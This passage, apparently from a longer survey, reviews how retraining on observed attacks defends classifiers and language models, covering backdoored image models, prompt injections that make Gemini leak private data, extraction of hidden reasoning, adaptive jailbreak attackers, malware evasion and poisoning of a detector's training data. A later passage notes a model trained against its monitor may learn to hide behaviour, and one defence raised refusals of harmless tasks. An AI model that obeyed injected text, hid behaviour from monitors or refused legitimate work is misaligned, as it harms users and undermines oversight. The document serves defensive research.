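This kind of retraining can use a divergence signal without anyone labelling the flagged inputs. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a method for image classifiers that a company got from someone it can't trust.

Suppose a company downloads a traffic-sign classifier from a public website. The person who trained it has planted a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave whenever a certain *trigger* appears. In this case, a stop sign with a Post-it note on it comes out as a speed limit sign. The company tests the classifier on its own photographs and finds nothing wrong, because none of them contains a Post-it note. NNoculation then works as follows:

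1. **Retrain a copy on noisy images.** The company takes its small set of clean, labelled photographs and replaces between 10% and 60% of the pixels with random values. It retrains a copy of the suspect model on the clean and noisy versions, with a high learning rate so that each step changes the weights a lot. It tries many combinations and rules out those that cost more than 3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. From the rest, it picks the highest learning rate and then the most noise. This weakens the backdoor even though the company doesn't know what the trigger is.
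2. **Run both models on live inputs.** If they agree, the system uses their shared answer. If they disagree, it uses the retrained copy's answer and sets the image aside.
3. **Learn the trigger.** After 200 such images, the company trains a *CycleGAN*, a system that learns to convert images from one collection so that they resemble another. One collection is the suspicious images and the other is 500 clean ones. The CycleGAN learns to add the trigger to a clean image.
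4. **Retrain on the correct labels.** The company adds the trigger to its own clean photographs. It already knows what each one shows, so a stop sign with an artificial Post-it note goes into the training set with the label "stop". It retrains both models on these images and the clean ones.
5. **Repeat.** Both models go back into use, and the system collects new disagreements.

The labels in the fourth step come from the clean photographs, so no analyst has to inspect the suspicious images. But some of those images are false alarms, and the proportion of false alarms depends on how common the attack is.

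One of the test models recognised faces, and its trigger was a pair of sunglasses. The trigger fooled the original model almost every time and the noise-trained copy 35% of the time. On clean images, the original was right 97.9% of the time and the copy 94.2%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 3.7% of them. If 200 of 1,000 incoming images contain the sunglasses, the models disagree on about 130 of those and on at least 30 of the other 800, so up to 81% of the suspicious images are attacks. If only 20 contain the sunglasses, the models disagree on about 13 attacks and at least 36 clean images, so roughly three-quarters of the suspicious images are clean. Veldanda and colleagues found that the final attack success rate dropped almost to zero once more than 4% of inputs contained the trigger, and in their main tests 20% did.

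About 70 of the 200 sunglasses images fool both models and so are never collected. Missing them does less harm than missing the jailbreaks described earlier, because they contain the same sunglasses as the other images. Retraining on the 130 collected images therefore also protects the model against the 70. Premise 3, that training on observed attacks also stops their variants, holds here because every attack depends on the same feature.

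Across eight backdoored models, the method cut attack success rates from 90–100% to below 4%, and in most cases to zero. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points, 3.5 on average. The accuracy of the sunglasses model dropped from 97.9% to 92.0%, so it made nearly four times as many mistakes on ordinary faces. When the method had only a quarter of the clean photographs, or two per person, the sunglasses still triggered the backdoor a third of the time and clean accuracy fell to 85.6%.

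### Triggers released one after another

An attacker could plant several triggers and save some for later. Veldanda and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with three triggers, each of which made the model identify the person as someone different. The attacker used lipstick and eyebrow highlighter first, and sunglasses only after the defender had retrained the model.

| Stage | Lipstick works | Eyebrow highlighter works | Sunglasses work | Accuracy on clean images |
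|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100% | 95.9% |
| After training on noise | 30.0% | 7.1% | 13.8% | 92.1% |
| After the attacker used lipstick and highlighter | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 91.5% |
| After the attacker used sunglasses | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.3% |

The first round of retraining on real attacks halved the success rate of the sunglasses trigger, before the defender had seen any sunglasses. The second round eliminated it without making the other two triggers effective again. Each round after the noise training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

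However, this attacker had to put all three triggers in the model before the company downloaded it and could not add more afterwards, whereas someone who writes jailbreaks can keep inventing new ones. Veldanda and colleagues also tested an attacker who tried to make the backdoored model resist the defender's first step by adding noise during training, but this did not help. They left more advanced attackers to future work.

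The method would need changes before it could protect a chatbot. Random pixel values have no obvious equivalent in text. Training the CycleGAN took about five hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, which is manageable for a small image classifier, but retraining two copies of a large language model after every 200 suspicious prompts would take a lot of computing power.

### A spam filter retrained on the attacks it misses

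elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, applied the retraining loop to a spam filter. Their filter was 98% accurate on ordinary emails from the Enron collection, a large public set of business email. They attacked it with TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until the filter gives the wrong verdict. TextFooler needs only the filter's answers and no knowledge of its weights.

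In ACAT, a detector examines the filter's internal features and picks out emails disguised in this way. The detector runs in the background, and the emails it finds become training data for the filter. The filter itself learns to handle disguised emails, so it can classify each email without waiting for the detector. Classifying 10,000 emails took 12.6 seconds, compared with 41.7 seconds for a system that ran the detector on each email first.

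The researchers compared two ways of retraining the filter on the new emails, plain fine-tuning and fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation, which is meant to limit forgetting.

| | Before retraining | After session 1 | After session 3 | Lowest accuracy on the original training emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.7% | 94.5% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 69.7% | 86.7% | 88.0% | About 99.6%, the same as before retraining |

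The first three columns show accuracy on a test set that included disguised emails. The headline rise from 69% to 88% in three sessions comes from the more cautious method. elShehaby and colleagues call the difference between the methods insignificant, but after the third session the averages were more than eight points apart, with standard deviations of about 1.2 points over five runs. With fine-tuning, the filter clearly learned more about the attack and forgot slightly more of what it had already learned. An operator might still prefer the cautious method, because most email isn't disguised, and even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary email can add up to many mistakes.

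The detector would probably supply worse training data in real use. It caught every disguised email in a test where half the emails were disguised, and wrongly flagged 7% of the ordinary ones. If only 1% of 10,000 emails were disguised, the same error rates would produce 100 correct flags and 693 false ones, so about seven in eight emails in the next training set would be ordinary messages mislabelled as attacks.

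The experiment also tested premise 3 only in its easiest form. All three sessions trained the filter against TextFooler, and elShehaby and colleagues did not report running TextFooler again on the updated filter to find new disguises. That kind of repeat attack defeated Carlini and Wagner's retrained image classifier.

### How Google DeepMind retrained Gemini

Google DeepMind retrained its Gemini 2.5 models to resist prompt injection. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind attacked the retrained model again.

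Suppose a user asks Gemini to summarise the day's emails, and one of them tells the model to send the user's passport number to a stranger. The attacker knows neither the number nor exactly what the user will ask, so the planted text has to work in many different conversations. The researchers therefore tested each injection *z* on *N* invented conversations and calculated

*attack success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ A(M(uᵢ, dᵢ, z), dᵢ)*

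In conversation *i*, *uᵢ* is the user's request, *dᵢ* is the private information, and *M* is the model's output. *A* is 1 if the output would send the private information to the attacker in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

Attacks of this kind are hard for a separate detector to catch because "forward this email" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from the user. A perplexity filter with a 1% false positive rate still let the best attack on the older Gemini 2.0 succeed more than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues argue that filters don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model doesn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from text it has only been asked to read.

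To build the training data, the researchers created a wide range of conversations with different tools, requests and private details. Automated attackers then wrote thousands of injections that the model obeyed. To get a safe answer for each one, the researchers added a warning to the prompt against revealing private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A second model checked that each answer made sense given only the user's request. The researchers then trained Gemini on the attacked conversations, without the warning, paired with these safe answers, so that it would learn to resist the attacks without being warned. They used the model's own answers to keep the training close to its normal behaviour and limit any loss of quality. They also added a stage of reinforcement learning.

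The researchers then ran three automated attacks directly against the new model. TAP and Actor Critic write injections in natural language, while Beam Search adds a string of random-looking text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
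| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. The model became much more resistant to random-looking text, but the best natural-language attack on the calendar tool still worked almost every time. The calendar's absence from the training data can't fully explain this, since the other two attacks' success rates fell more on the calendar than on email. TAP also needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar injection for Gemini 2.5, half as many as for Gemini 2.0.

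Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust when tested with old attacks. Shi and colleagues collected 1,799 prompts with injections they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. Premise 3 therefore held fairly well for attackers who reused old injections, and much less well for those who reran the same search on the updated model.

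The table compares two generations of Gemini, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining. Gemini 2.5 is generally more capable, and Shi and colleagues think this probably helped the natural-language attacks, because a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. So the retraining may have achieved more than the figures suggest.

Shi and colleagues also tested the warning on its own and together with the new model. For TAP attacks on the calendar tool, the results were:

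| | No warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

In this case, adding a few sentences of warning to the prompt lowered the rate far more than moving to a new generation of the model, and using both lowered it the most. But the warning is hard to use in a real product, because people sometimes want an assistant to share private information, for instance when it books a flight. Google DeepMind treats retraining as one layer of defence among several.

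Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's general abilities if the developer makes a serious effort. They cite the retrained Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1,392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, which was level with other top models. The score shows that the model was good, but to measure the training's effect on its abilities, they would need to compare it with an otherwise identical model that skipped the adversarial training.

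### OpenAI's browser agent

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its automated attacker against the Atlas browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this feedback to revise the injection several times before producing a final version. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outside users, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

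The attacker found injections that led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that human testers had not found. OpenAI trains the agent mainly on attacks that currently work. This should avoid wasting effort on attacks the agent already resists, but someone has to check later whether it still resists them.

In December 2025, a new class of attacks led OpenAI to release a retrained model with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI's post about the update includes no attack success rates for either the model or the safeguards. OpenAI says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. It later described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this again compares two whole models.

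### From 54% to 0.2%

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports a much larger improvement. *Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. People can use it without permission to copy a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for this because it contains steps that the final answer omits. OpenAI had already dealt with a real case, described in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Starting in July, people had manipulated their conversations with the model to get it to reproduce its hidden reasoning.

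OpenAI ran automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses and tried to recover the reasoning behind an answer to an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated ones. According to a news report in Chinese, IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, the results combine six attacking models. In a second test, which targeted the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

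The improvement can't be credited to retraining alone, because OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards together. According to IT之家, OpenAI trained the new model to recognise and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, and used classifiers to check both inputs and outputs. It also changed its API to tie hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection also can't read the new models' reasoning.

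These restrictions may account for much of the fall. They seem most useful against attacks on reasoning from earlier requests, where the success rate fell 270-fold. They should help less against attacks on reasoning behind the current request, where the rate fell about 25-fold. The classifiers could account for some or most of that smaller fall. The two tests may also differ in other ways.

OpenAI's figures cover the old model with the old safeguards and the new model with the new ones, but neither model with the other's safeguards. A comparison like the one Google DeepMind made with its warning would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also applying some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Testing that version against the same attackers would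 show roughly how much those improvements help without the new model.

OpenAI ran the test with its own attackers. They adapted to the defence, which makes the test much stronger than replaying old attacks, but an outside group might try methods that OpenAI's attackers did not. At a success rate of 0.2%, someone with many accounts could also still succeed, since a thousand independent attempts would have about an 86% chance of at least one success. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for unauthorised distillation.

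The new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The documentation says OpenAI adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests as a result. A company that tested only for theft of hidden reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the regression.

Classifiers can also provide the feedback for training, but a model trained against its own monitor may learn to hide a behaviour instead of dropping it. The usual precaution is to keep some monitors out of training so that they can still detect behaviour the model has learned to hide from the others.

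## Attackers who respond to each update

Most of the injections that had worked on Gemini 2.0 failed on Gemini 2.5, but the same automated attackers then found new ones that worked. Attackers can do this with every new version of a detector or deployed model, and the company has to retrain each time. Premise 4 requires an update to arrive before the attacker has switched to a new attack. If switching takes an afternoon, even daily updates come too late, unless the attacker eventually runs out of new attacks to try.

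### Retraining until no new evasion appears

A company can play out these rounds itself before it releases anything. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe an algorithm for this, called RAD. It starts with labelled examples of harmless inputs and attacks, and works with any method of training a classifier:

1. Train a classifier on the examples.
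2. For each attack, compute the attacker's *best response*, the altered version that serves the attacker best against this classifier.
3. Add each altered version to the training data with the label "attack", unless it is already there.
4. Repeat from the first step, and stop when the data already contain all the attacker's responses.

In the main tests, the attacker wants the lowest possible score, but larger alterations carry a larger penalty. If the search finds no alteration that gets past the classifier, the attacker sends the original.

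An ordinary spam filter learns to make few mistakes on emails as they are. The company really wants few mistakes after the spammers have responded. Li and colleagues call this quantity the *adversarial risk*:

*L_A(β) = Σ_harmless ℓ(g_β(x), −1) + Σ_attacks ℓ(g_β(O(β, x)), +1) + α‖β‖ᵖ*

Here *g_β* is the classifier with weights *β*. It outputs +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless input. *O(β, x)* is the attacker's best response when the original attack is *x*, and *ℓ* measures the error. The last term discourages large weights. The adversarial risk is hard to minimise directly because every change to *β* also changes the attacker's responses.

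RAD minimises a simpler quantity, *L_N(β)*, which is the ordinary training error on the original examples and all the altered versions. Li and colleagues prove that once the algorithm has stopped,

*min L_A ≤ L_N(β) for every β*

The training error is an upper bound on the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier of this type could achieve. This holds because the algorithm stops only when the training data already contain the attacker's best responses to the final classifier. The training error therefore includes every error those responses cause, and errors on other examples can only increase it.

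Suppose the final classifier makes 4 mistakes on 1,000 harmless emails, 100 spam emails and 300 altered versions of the spam. If we count mistakes and ignore the last term, it will make at most 4 mistakes on the original 1,100 emails after the spammers have responded.

The proof works only if the company never removes examples. A company might drop some altered attacks to restore the original balance between attacks and harmless inputs, but then the data may lack the best responses to the final classifier. The proof also requires the company to keep retraining until no new examples appear. Retraining must eventually reach that point if the number of possible inputs is finite, and in the experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

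The program that plays the attacker must also find the exact best response, and only one response can be best. For many kinds of attack, no known method finds it in a reasonable time, and a real attacker may find a better response than the program does. Li and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result for a program that searches from several random starting points and sometimes misses the best response. For example, if the data contain 1,000 attacks and the program misses the best response 1% of the time, the bound rises by about 19 mistakes, with 95% confidence.

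Both results cover only the attacks in the training data and the kinds of alteration that the program considers. They also don't apply to a company that waits for real attacks and retrains on those. When such a company releases a new version, its data may not yet include the attacks that work best against that version.

In the experiments, RAD made spam filters and classifiers of handwritten digits much more robust. The retrained versions did about equally well whether alterations were easy or hard for the attacker to make. They were never significantly worse than the ordinary versions on unaltered digits. An earlier method that minimised adversarial risk directly could handle only 10 to 30 features. RAD did nearly as well on emails with 30 features, and it also worked with 2,000.

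### A gap the attacker can cross

Suppose a detector gives each input a score. Harmless inputs score at most 5, attacks score at least 8, and the company sets the threshold at the midpoint, 6.5. An attacker then finds a way to lower an attack's score by 2, so an attack that used to score 8 now scores 6 and gets through.

The company adds this attack to its data and retrains. The lowest attack score is now 6, so the midpoint moves to 5.5 and the detector catches the altered attack. The attacker's best response is still the attack that scores 6, which is already in the data, so the algorithm stops.

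Suppose another attacker can lower the score by 4. The attack then scores 4, which is inside the harmless range, so no threshold separates it from all harmless inputs. If the company still uses the midpoint, the threshold moves to 4.5, and the detector misses the attack and flags some harmless inputs. The algorithm stops here too, because 4 is already in the data and it stops when no *new* evasion appears, even if an old one still works. The theorem still holds, but the training error is above zero, so the bound does not rule out a successful attack.

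The company could catch the attack by setting the threshold just below 4, but it would also flag every harmless prompt that scores above the threshold. If 2% of harmless prompts score above 4, the chatbot company, which receives a million prompts a day, would get nearly 20,000 false alarms a day.

The outcome depends on whether the attacker can cross the 3-point gap between 5 and 8. Retraining can only move the threshold within that gap. To widen the gap, the company has to measure something else that distinguishes the altered attack from a harmless input.

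The theorem's conditions matter in this example too. If the company's simulated attacker can lower the score by only 2, the threshold will be 5.5, and a real attacker who can lower it by 2.8 gets through with a score of 5.2. If the company later deletes the altered attacks from its data, the threshold goes back to 6.5 and the old trick works again.

### Ten rounds of malware against a detector

An early experiment with repeated rounds went badly for the defender. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, a neural network that disguises malware by adding features found in other programs. The detectors used 160 features, each recording whether a program makes a particular call to the operating system. One detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. MalGAN cut the share of malware that this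 detector caught from 95.4% to 0.2%.

Hu and Tan then retrained the random forest on the disguised malware, and the retrained detector caught all of it. They retrained MalGAN against the new detector, and the detection rate fell back to zero. They repeated this ten times with the same result. MalGAN needed no more than one pass through its training data to evade each new detector, far less than its first training took.

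RAD's good results, which seem to contradict this, came against a different kind of attacker. In RAD's main tests, an attacker was penalised more for larger alterations, while MalGAN could add any of the 160 features without penalty, so it could probably make most malware resemble harmless programs. RAD is guaranteed to stop eventually if the number of possible inputs is finite, but 160 yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, so the guarantee may be of little practical use.

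The result also depended heavily on the attacker and the detector. *Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) compared MalGAN with two later generators, Mal-LSGAN and the paper's own Mal-D2GAN, on five types of detector. Each detector caught all the disguised malware after it was retrained. The table gives the share it caught after the generator was then retrained too.

| Detector | MalGAN | Mal-LSGAN | Mal-D2GAN |
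|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 17.0% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Decision tree | 36.9% | 20.1% | 0.9% |
| AdaBoost | 20.7% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Gradient boosting | 43.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.3% | 11.1% | 14.7% |

Random forest detectors caught almost nothing against Mal-D2GAN, but a company that tested its own only against Mal-LSGAN would think that retraining had solved the problem. The nearest-neighbours detector, which compares each program with similar known ones, did well against MalGAN but badly against Mal-LSGAN and Mal-D2GAN.

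MalGAN was much weaker here than in 2017, even before any retraining. The random forest caught 31.8% of its disguised malware on the test set, compared with less than 1% in Hu and Tan's experiments, possibly because Hoang and colleagues trained the generators for only 20 passes through the data. In 2017, MalGAN needed about 40 to bring detection close to zero. Hoang and colleagues also had 20,000 programs instead of 180,000. An attacker with more time or data might therefore have done better than the table shows.

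### Attacks kept out of the training data and let in

These experiments don't separate the effect of regular retraining from the effect of training on the attacks themselves. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, separated the two for detectors of Android malware. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, trained each detector on those from 2021, and updated it every month until the end of 2024. Each month, they added correct labels for 400 new apps (about one in twelve, on average), in most cases those the detector was least sure about.

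The strongest attacker knew everything about each month's detector. This attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to a malicious one, always choosing the piece that lowered its score the most, but could not remove anything. The researchers compared several arrangements:

- **Attacks kept out.** The attacker targets each new version, but the altered apps never enter the training data.
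- **Attacks let in.** The altered apps replace the originals, so some of them are among the 400 that receive labels.
- **Attackers avoid labelling.** The altered apps can still enter the data, but the attacker keeps adding code until the detector is confident that the app is harmless, so that it probably won't be among the 400.

The table shows a selection of the detectors. Evasion is the share of correctly detected malware that the attacker then gets past the detector.

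| Detector | F1 with no attackers | Evasion, attacks kept out | Evasion, attacks let in | F1, attacks let in | Evasion, attackers avoid labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| TIF | 39.6 | 100% | 96.7% | 1.9 | 99.4% |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 100% | 79.6% | 7.5 | 72.7% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 55.4% | 17.4 | 49.5% |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 26.0% | 32.3 | 20.7% |
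| DeepSets, open vocabulary | 48.1 | 96.5% | 24.5% | 36.7 | 24.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.4 | 0% |

Monthly retraining on other apps gave most of these detectors no protection, but training on the attacks helped some of them a great deal. The evasion rate against DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 100% to 26%. Training on the attacks made almost no difference to TIF, and none to Drebin, a simple detector that adds up a weight for each feature. The evasion rates with and without this training aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers averaged monthly rates when they left attacks out of the training data and pooled all the months when they included them. However, the differences between detectors are much too large for this to explain.

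Avoiding the labellers helped the attacker slightly against TIF, but hurt slightly against DRMD and the random forest. An attacker could also do damage without full knowledge of the detector. When the researchers kept attacks out of the training data, adding random pieces of code succeeded 62.3% of the time on average against the detectors without MalSets' type of protection.

MalSets, the researchers' own design, withstands these attacks because adding code to malware can't lower its score. In a detector that adds up points, it can. If malware scores 6, each added piece of harmless code takes off 0.1, and the detector flags anything above zero, then 60 pieces are enough to get the malware through. MalSets makes 200 internal measurements, keeps the highest value that any feature gives for each one, and combines these values using weights that can't be negative. An added feature can raise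 a highest value but never lower it.

In the threshold example, this would be like having an attacker who can't lower the score at all. But MalSets can't count harmless features as evidence that an app is harmless, which makes it less accurate when there are no attackers. Its F1 score was then 38.4, compared with 48.1 for the DeepSets version without this restriction. When attacks entered the training data, the DeepSets version fell to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attackers also avoided labelling, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. The restriction is therefore worthwhile if these attacks are common enough.

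The protection works only against attackers who add things. Herzog and colleagues say attackers could also remove or disguise code, but they did not test this. Like ConfGuard's rule for engines, the protection has no obvious equivalent for chatbots.

### Training attackers and an intrusion detector together

*Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, 2026) tested a full retraining loop for network intrusion detection. The attackers are programs that learn by trial and error to alter malicious traffic until it scores below the detector's threshold. A separate anomaly detector examines the altered traffic and stores what it flags.

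The system retrains after 20,000 evasions or on a scheduled date. It trains a new version on a mix of stored attacks, ordinary traffic and older data. It releases the new version only if it has a higher F1 score and an acceptable false positive rate on held-out data.

Before retraining, the attackers reduced every detector's F1 score for malicious traffic to zero. Overall accuracy stayed high because most of the traffic was harmless. If 1% of traffic is malicious, a detector that labels all traffic harmless is 99% accurate. After retraining, detection was nearly perfect again, and the best detector had an F1 score of 100.

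The researchers' procedure ends with a test on fresh attacks, but how much the test proves depends on how the attackers produced them. If they developed the attacks against the old detector, the test can show only that the new detector catches attacks the old one missed.

The attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. They saw the detector's exact score after each of up to ten queries per attempt, and could change all 39 features independently. On a real network, some of those changes would be impossible or would break the attack. Ioannou and colleagues cite a study in which Tan and colleagues altered live traffic. When they changed only the timing, they evaded detectors at most 35.7% of the time. In smaller tests, Ioannou and colleagues restricted which features the attackers could change, and also cut the query limit to five or three. The attackers became less efficient, but the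 detectors' performance still collapsed before retraining.

The defender had an advantage too. All the malicious traffic in the main dataset was botnet traffic that other programs had already altered to evade detection, so the detector trained on disguised attacks from the start and never had to recognise ordinary ones. The researchers describe their results as evidence from a controlled test and don't claim that the system is ready for real networks.

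Waiting for 20,000 evasions to trigger retraining could also be a problem in practice. An attacker who needs only one successful break-in would be finished long before retraining started, unless a scheduled update came first. Evasions that the anomaly detector misses would not reach the training data.

### Jailbreaks against a defence that keeps learning

SED, a defence for language models described in *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), learns without changing any weights, as GuardrailAgent does. After each conversation, a language model judges whether the deployed model did something harmful. If it did, SED writes a rule for recognising and responding to such requests. For later requests, it adds up to three of the most relevant rules, along with the broader rules that cover them, to the deployed model's instructions.

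Le and colleagues tested it with two automated attackers, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming. Both revise their prompts after seeing how the defended model answers, up to a fixed number of queries for each harmful request. The table gives their success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a detector, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a stored collection, did not change during the test.

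| Deployed model and attacker | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
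| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

With DeepSeek, Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of prompts written in advance from 25.6% to 8.2%, but it made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo, which could keep revising its prompts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), cited by Le and colleagues, similarly found that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

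SED did much better than SafeHarbor with DeepSeek, but its lead was small in some of the other tests. With Kimi K3, the lead was less than two percentage points against AutoDAN-Turbo. This may be because Kimi K3 resists more attacks by itself, which leaves SED with less to improve and fewer failures to learn from.

To test how much continued learning mattered, Le and colleagues stopped one copy of SED from writing new rules after the first 100 harmful requests. X-Teaming's attacks on GLM 5.2 succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence, 13.4% with the frozen copy and 9.4% with the copy that kept learning. Most of the improvement therefore came from the early rules, but later ones still helped.

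Writing general rules also worked better than just storing past attacks. With DeepSeek, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.3% of the time when the system only looked up similar attacks that had succeeded before. The success rate fell to 28.1% when the system turned those attacks into rules, and to 17.8% when it also merged and grouped related rules.

In one test, a frozen set of rules that SED had learned from attacks raised the refusal rate on harmless tasks from zero to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during harmless tasks, the judge sometimes misclassified legitimate steps as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar tasks. The judge also ran on the same language model as the system it was judging, so it may miss the same things.

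### What the attackers could do

The experiments gave attackers very different powers, which makes their success rates hard to compare.

| Experiment | Could the attacker respond to the updated version? | Limit on the attacker | Did the attack have to keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes, in every round | A cost for larger changes, with no query limit in the main tests | Only indirectly, through that cost |
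| Hu and Tan | Yes, in all ten rounds | No stated query limit | The attacker could only add features, but the test did not run the altered programs |
| Hoang and colleagues | Yes, after the detector's retraining | No stated query limit | The same as for Hu and Tan |
| Herzog and colleagues | Yes, with full knowledge every month | 100 pieces of code, with no query limit for the strongest attacker | The attacker could only add code, and the researchers calculated the effect from stored measurements |
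| Ioannou and colleagues | The procedure includes a final test on fresh attacks | 10 queries per attempt | Not in the main tests |
| Le and colleagues | Yes, by querying the live defence | A fixed number of queries per harmful request | Yes, the model had to do something harmful |

Researchers can most easily check that an attack still works when it is a jailbreak, because the harmful answer the attacker wants is also what they measure. A malware experiment that only changes a list of features may count an evasion as successful even if a real program with those changes would no longer run, so the number of evasions can overstate the danger.

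### What a fair test requires

If the chatbot company wants to know whether its weekly retraining works, it should let attackers search from scratch against each new version, as in the Gemini tests, and not just replay last week's jailbreaks.

The company should run several rounds and end each one after the attackers have responded to the retraining. If the test ends just after a retraining, the defender looks good because the attackers haven't responded yet. A trend over ten rounds is more informative. If the attackers need more queries or succeed less often each round, the retraining is helping, even if some attacks still get through. After the last round, the company should also test the detector on attacks from earlier rounds, in case retraining has made it worse at catching them.

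The experiment with Mal-D2GAN shows that one kind of attacker isn't enough. The company should include attackers that had no part in producing the training data, preferably some of them human. People may find ideas that no program has tried, though they aren't always the stronger attackers. In Li and colleagues' study, people who tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter were much less successful than the automated attacks.

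Attackers should have the same limits on queries, time and knowledge against every version, and the company should report their success at several limits. AutoDAN-Turbo made 98 out of 100 harmful requests succeed against DeepSeek with no defence, after a median of 3 attempts. Against SED, 10 succeeded, after a median of 11.5. A test that stopped after 11 attempts would have missed half of those ten. Requiring more attempts helps if the company limits how often each user can try, but it helps less if an attacker can open many accounts.

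A fair test also shouldn't give the attacker unrealistic power. Altered malware should still run, altered traffic should still carry out the attack, and a reworded jailbreak should still get a harmful answer. If the real system shows only verdicts, a test that reveals exact scores is useful as a worst case, but the company should also test attackers who see only verdicts before it estimates how often real attackers will succeed.

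Every version should also be tested on recent harmless prompts, with the threshold already fixed. A detector can also have a low evasion rate and still detect malware poorly, because Herzog and colleagues count only malware that the detector would have caught without an attack. One of their detectors had an evasion rate of zero but an F1 score of just 13.1. It was so bad at telling malware from harmless apps that an attacker had little need to evade it.

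To find out what the retraining contributes, the company could compare the copy retrained on attacks with two others, one frozen and one retrained on the same schedule without the attacks. If both do as well as the first, training on attacks has added nothing. If only the frozen copy does worse, the benefit comes from keeping up with ordinary changes in what users ask. Each copy should face attackers who have practised on it, because an attack developed against one may fail against the others.

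Finally, at least some attackers should know how the company chooses its training data. They may hide their best attacks from the labellers, as some did in the Android experiment, or save them until after a release. They may also send inputs meant to corrupt the next version.

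## Attackers who corrupt the training data

Premise 5, that the attacker cannot control what the system learns, can hold at best approximately if a company trains on its users' prompts. The practical question is how far an attacker can shift the detector with as many prompts as they can send.

An attacker who poisons the data may have one of three aims:

- Teaching the detector that attacks are normal. The attacker sends slightly suspicious prompts that get through. The detector learns to treat them as harmless and later lets through something worse.
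- Making it block harmless users. The attacker fills obvious attacks with the vocabulary of, say, chemistry homework. The detector learns that these words are signs of an attack and turns students away, until the company loosens it or switches it off.
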